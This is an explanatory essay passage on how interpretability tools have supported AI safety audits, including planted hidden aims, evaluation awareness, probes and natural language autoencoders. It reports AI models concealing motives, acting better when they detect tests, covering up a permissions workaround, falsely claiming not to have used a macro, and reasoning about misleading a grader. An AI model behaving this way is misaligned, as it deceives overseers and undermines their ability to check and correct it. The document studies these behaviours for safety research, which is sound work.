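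According to IBTimes UK, Yudkowsky gave the sharpest sceptical response to the essay, answering with a parable and not accepting its conclusions. The article doesn't include the parable, so it is unclear from the article which of the essay's steps he rejects. His older objections would apply even if every neuron were readable. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that discovering that a model is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a more powerful one that isn't. He also argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces thoughts that are harder to detect. Amodei's cycle of scanning and retraining carries this danger. Cammarata's evidence about single neurons doesn't answer either objection.

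### Narrower claims of absence

Sharkey and 28 colleagues, including Nanda, think researchers may be able to support some claims that a model lacks a particular mechanism or ability. Claiming that a model has no mechanism for deliberate misbehaviour would require substantial progress in both dividing networks into parts and describing those parts. A claim about one kind of misbehaviour could require less. If researchers could identify all of a model's components, even rough descriptions might show that none of them concerned biological weapons. The researchers could then predict that the model probably couldn't tell anyone how to make one.

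This example is a claim about knowledge, which is easier to support than a claim about aims. A model without the relevant facts can't recite detailed instructions for making a weapon, though it could work some of those facts out from general biology or read them in a document that a user supplied. Deception depends less on specialized facts, because a model that can explain things clearly and predict what people will believe already has most of what it needs to deceive them.

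A partly explained network can also support claims that compare one model with the next. Another comment under Nanda's essay suggests that AI systems that are nearly aligned will tend either to help people align the next generation or to pretend to, and that interpretability only has to show which is happening. Researchers could check whether deception was high and rising or low and falling from one model to the next without listing every feature. Their measure of deception would have to work equally well on both models, because deception would also seem to fall if the newer model were better at evading the measure.

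Formal verification is at the other extreme. It proves mathematically that a system has a certain property for every input in a stated range, and engineers already use it for some safety-critical software. Sharkey and colleagues judge that verifying large, general AI systems would require far more understanding than current interpretability provides, and that the existing proofs about tiny transformers were very difficult to produce. For a system that acts in the world, researchers would have to model not only the network but also whatever it interacts with, and it may be impossible to describe an environment such as the internet precisely enough for a proof.

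They raise two other problems that affect any claim that a model lacks an ability, however narrow the claim. First, most interpretability research explains how a model produces a single token, but many abilities take many steps. An agent can write a note, read it an hour later and act on it, and an explanation of each step might not reveal the plan that connects them. Second, claims about a model apply only to the weights that researchers examined. Further training can hide an ability that the original model had, and simple changes can bring it back. If a company trains a model to refuse questions about weapons and researchers then find no active mechanism for answering them, a user who can retrain the model may be able to restore the mechanism.

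If a model kept learning after its release, its weights would change and explanations of it could quickly go out of date. One reply under Nanda's essay suggests that ordinary updates would do little damage unless they took a sizeable fraction of the computation used in the original training. Developers with the resources for that much training could presumably update the explanations too, but each time they would have to recheck any claim that the model lacks something.

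## What have partial explanations contributed to safety audits of real models?

Auditors have only had partial explanations of language models' internals. They have used the neurons, features or other internal signals they could interpret, usually to explain behaviour that ordinary testing had already found. It is harder to show that a partial explanation reveals something that testing missed.

### Switching off the neurons behind a mistake

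Choi and colleagues described the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct partly for use in an interface that Transluce released in October 2024. When the model answers a question, the interface groups the most active neurons by the meaning of their descriptions. Users can search for neurons by topic and switch off a whole group.

Transluce's best-known example is Llama's mistake of ranking 9.11 above 9.8. Some of the active neurons had descriptions about Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. This suggests that the model was treating the numbers as verses or dates, since verse 9:11 comes after 9:8 and 11 September comes after 8 September. When Transluce switched off such neurons, the model ranked the numbers correctly.

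A reader's comment under *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the company, describes a similar repair. Llama had answered that there are no r's in "berry". The reader found active neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly counted two.

In both cases, anyone could see the mistake without looking inside the model. Examining the neurons suggested a plausible cause and provided a repair that needed no retraining. But one corrected answer is weak evidence for the cause, because a model that gets a simple question wrong might change its answer after almost any disturbance. A better test of the rupee explanation would suppress the same number of other neurons for comparison, try many other words, and check that the model could still answer questions about India. The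 comment doesn't mention any of these checks.

Because the descriptions cover mainly strong activations, a neuron labelled "rupees" might also be doing something else when the model counts letters.

### Finding an aim that researchers had planted

A model with a hidden aim is harder to audit because its answers may look normal. In 2025, Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have such an aim. It sought high scores from its reward model, the separate model that scores answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken.

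They planted the aim in two stages. First, they trained the model on text that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a preference against advising users to see a doctor. They then trained the model further to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

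Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its aim was. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Interpretability helped the successful teams, whose methods included sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke the behaviour with unusual prompts. Access beyond conversation made a large difference, but we can't tell from this exercise whether a team with interpretability tools and no training data would have succeeded.

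A later paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason for doubt. It describes an earlier Anthropic study in which AI agents audited the same model. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. Most outside auditors would not have those documents, and a model could also pick up an aim that no single document describes.

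### What developers looked for before release

Anthropic published a *System Card* (2025) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to describe the model's abilities and risks. It was the company's first system card to include tests from mechanistic interpretability, which take up about 26 pages. The researchers compared the model's internal representations at different points in training and studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

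Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers reveal some of its awareness of being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model called out its testers or refused to answer about 13 per cent of the time, much more often than earlier models. But it could also recognize a test without mentioning it. The researchers found that the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training.

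The researchers then inhibited the model's representations of being tested and observed its behavior. To find such a representation, researchers can run the model on a prompt stating that it is being tested and on a matched prompt that doesn't, then subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is a direction in the running state. Subtracting some of that direction while the model works should make it act more as if the situation were real.

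When Anthropic applied this test to Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, the model's deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Part of the model's good conduct in ordinary tests may therefore have depended on recognizing them as tests, which behavioural scores alone can miss. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model anyway. The test requires only one direction in the network, and nearly everything else can remain unexplained. However, that direction may represent more than awareness of tests. If it also represents a general suspicion of users, removing that suspicion could itself change the model's behaviour.

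The search was broader for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced nine days earlier. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activations during reinforcement learning. It also includes case studies of overly aggressive actions and of two cover-ups, one of a way around the model's permissions and the other of its access to the correct answer to a task. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, lists features such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

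Anthropic gives these analyses a supporting role. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it writes that it "experimented with" interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, but that the risk from misalignment, while very low, was higher than for earlier models. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, not because of anything found in its features.

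*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and states some of its verdicts more confidently than its methods justify. It also points out that the AI evaluators mostly come from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

### Translating a whole activation into text

Labels for neurons or features restrict an auditor to a fixed vocabulary. A natural language autoencoder avoids this restriction by writing a few short paragraphs about the model's running state at one token, but it doesn't explain any individual neuron.

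Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the running state as if it were a word and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original running state. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible. For a running state h and a reconstruction ĥ, the score is

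fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average running state. This is the same kind of measure as the R² that OpenAI's code computes for neuron explanations. If running states lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.3, the score is 0.7.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first have Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarize the information a language model would need at the end of each one. Training both copies on these summaries typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A fair part of the final score can therefore come from training on summaries written without access to the model's internal state.

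The score doesn't directly reward truth, or even readable English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A more serious problem is that many of the descriptions' specific claims are false. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. These checks cover only claims about the input text,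 because nobody can check claims about what the model is "thinking" by reading the text.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, warn users of the public version on Neuronpedia about this fault and ask researchers for reliable benchmarks that are hard to game. In an experiment they describe as unscientific, they also tried using the method to label the features of sparse autoencoders. The verbalizer sometimes wrote a reasonable label, but when the reconstructor turned an existing label back into the feature's direction, the match was almost always very bad.

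### What the translations added to audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Testing had revealed the behaviour but not its cause. The translations showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt, and well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples were faulty, with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The false details in the translations hardly matter here, because the researchers confirmed their suspicion by checking the data itself.

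In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The testers had rigged the code execution tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deliberate concealment. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph, a separate method based on sparse autoencoder features, also showed that the model had worked out the answer early. The evidence that it hadn't planned to deceive still comes mostly from the translations.

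During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. An attentive reader could have caught the false statement, but the method's translations also described the model reasoning about how to mislead whatever was grading the task, and none of this reasoning appeared in its written output.

The most systematic results concern evaluation awareness. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him. In the transcript the researchers present, its written reasoning never mentions a test, but the translations describe "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

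To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any translation indicated a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of these ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. It wrote this in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in only one evaluation, the blackmail test. For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

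These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. The choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary and greatly affects the result. If each of the 50 translations independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware, and a 1 per cent chance would raise that to about 40 per cent. The method can also miss awareness, and in the blackmail test it found less than the model had expressed in writing.

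Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness of being tested stayed the same or fell in every one, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise. Strengthening or weakening the direction for being tested also changed the measure as they expected.

### The hidden aim again, without the training data

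Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the planted aim and had an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, audit it with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Neither the natural language autoencoder nor the sparse autoencoder was trained on the invented documents.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding a natural language autoencoder | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
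|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could identify the root cause | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No gain, because searching was already effective | No reliable gain |

In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found translations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but no clear feature for the idea that connected them. An auditor could have labelled all of those features correctly without finding the model's aim. The natural language autoencoder was better at revealing that connection, though it didn't help the agent find significantly more of the biases.

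This is the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can replace access to its training data, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained natural language autoencoders at a later layer, the translations mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but helps the tools being tested. Finally, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the invented paper. Its output may have come partly from that memory and not only from the activations, though it would still be useful to an auditor.

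### When a simple probe works better

An auditor who already knows what to look for may not need these explanations. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes, which learn a weighted sum of a model's activations from labelled examples, did better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features. The probes' advantage was clearest on kinds of prompts missing from the training examples, where researchers had hoped interpretable features would be most useful.

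This comparison is stricter than the one in Shone and Dunlap's work, where neurons chosen by their meanings generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. A keyword search is a weak baseline, while a probe can use any information that a weighted sum can extract, including information in directions that have no label and that an autoencoder doesn't reproduce.

Probes also take far less computation. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so explaining a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 specialized processors, not counting the initial training on summaries. A probe needs only one multiplication per activation and a sum, so it can run on every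 conversation.

But a probe detects only what its labelled examples train it to detect. Nobody would have trained one to detect whether Opus 4.6 believed that an English-speaking user was secretly Russian. The DeepMind result favours probes for monitoring a known danger. Readable explanations can help an auditor work out why a model did something strange, because they can suggest a cause that the auditor had not considered.

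### Whether coverage played any part

None of these findings depends on a coverage figure, and nearly every one concerns a specific mistake, cause or aim. Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Mythos Preview's misalignment was very low is broader, but the company says it based that judgement on many kinds of evidence, including interpretability.

Natural language autoencoders explain 60 to 80 per cent of variance, which is the closest this work comes to a coverage figure. That figure would be a poor basis for a claim of safety. A model with a planted backdoor, which makes it misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. Variance explained is also an unreliable guide to how useful the translations are. Of the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared, Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of variance explained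 throughout training, yet its translations did best on four of the five tests of whether they contained the right information.
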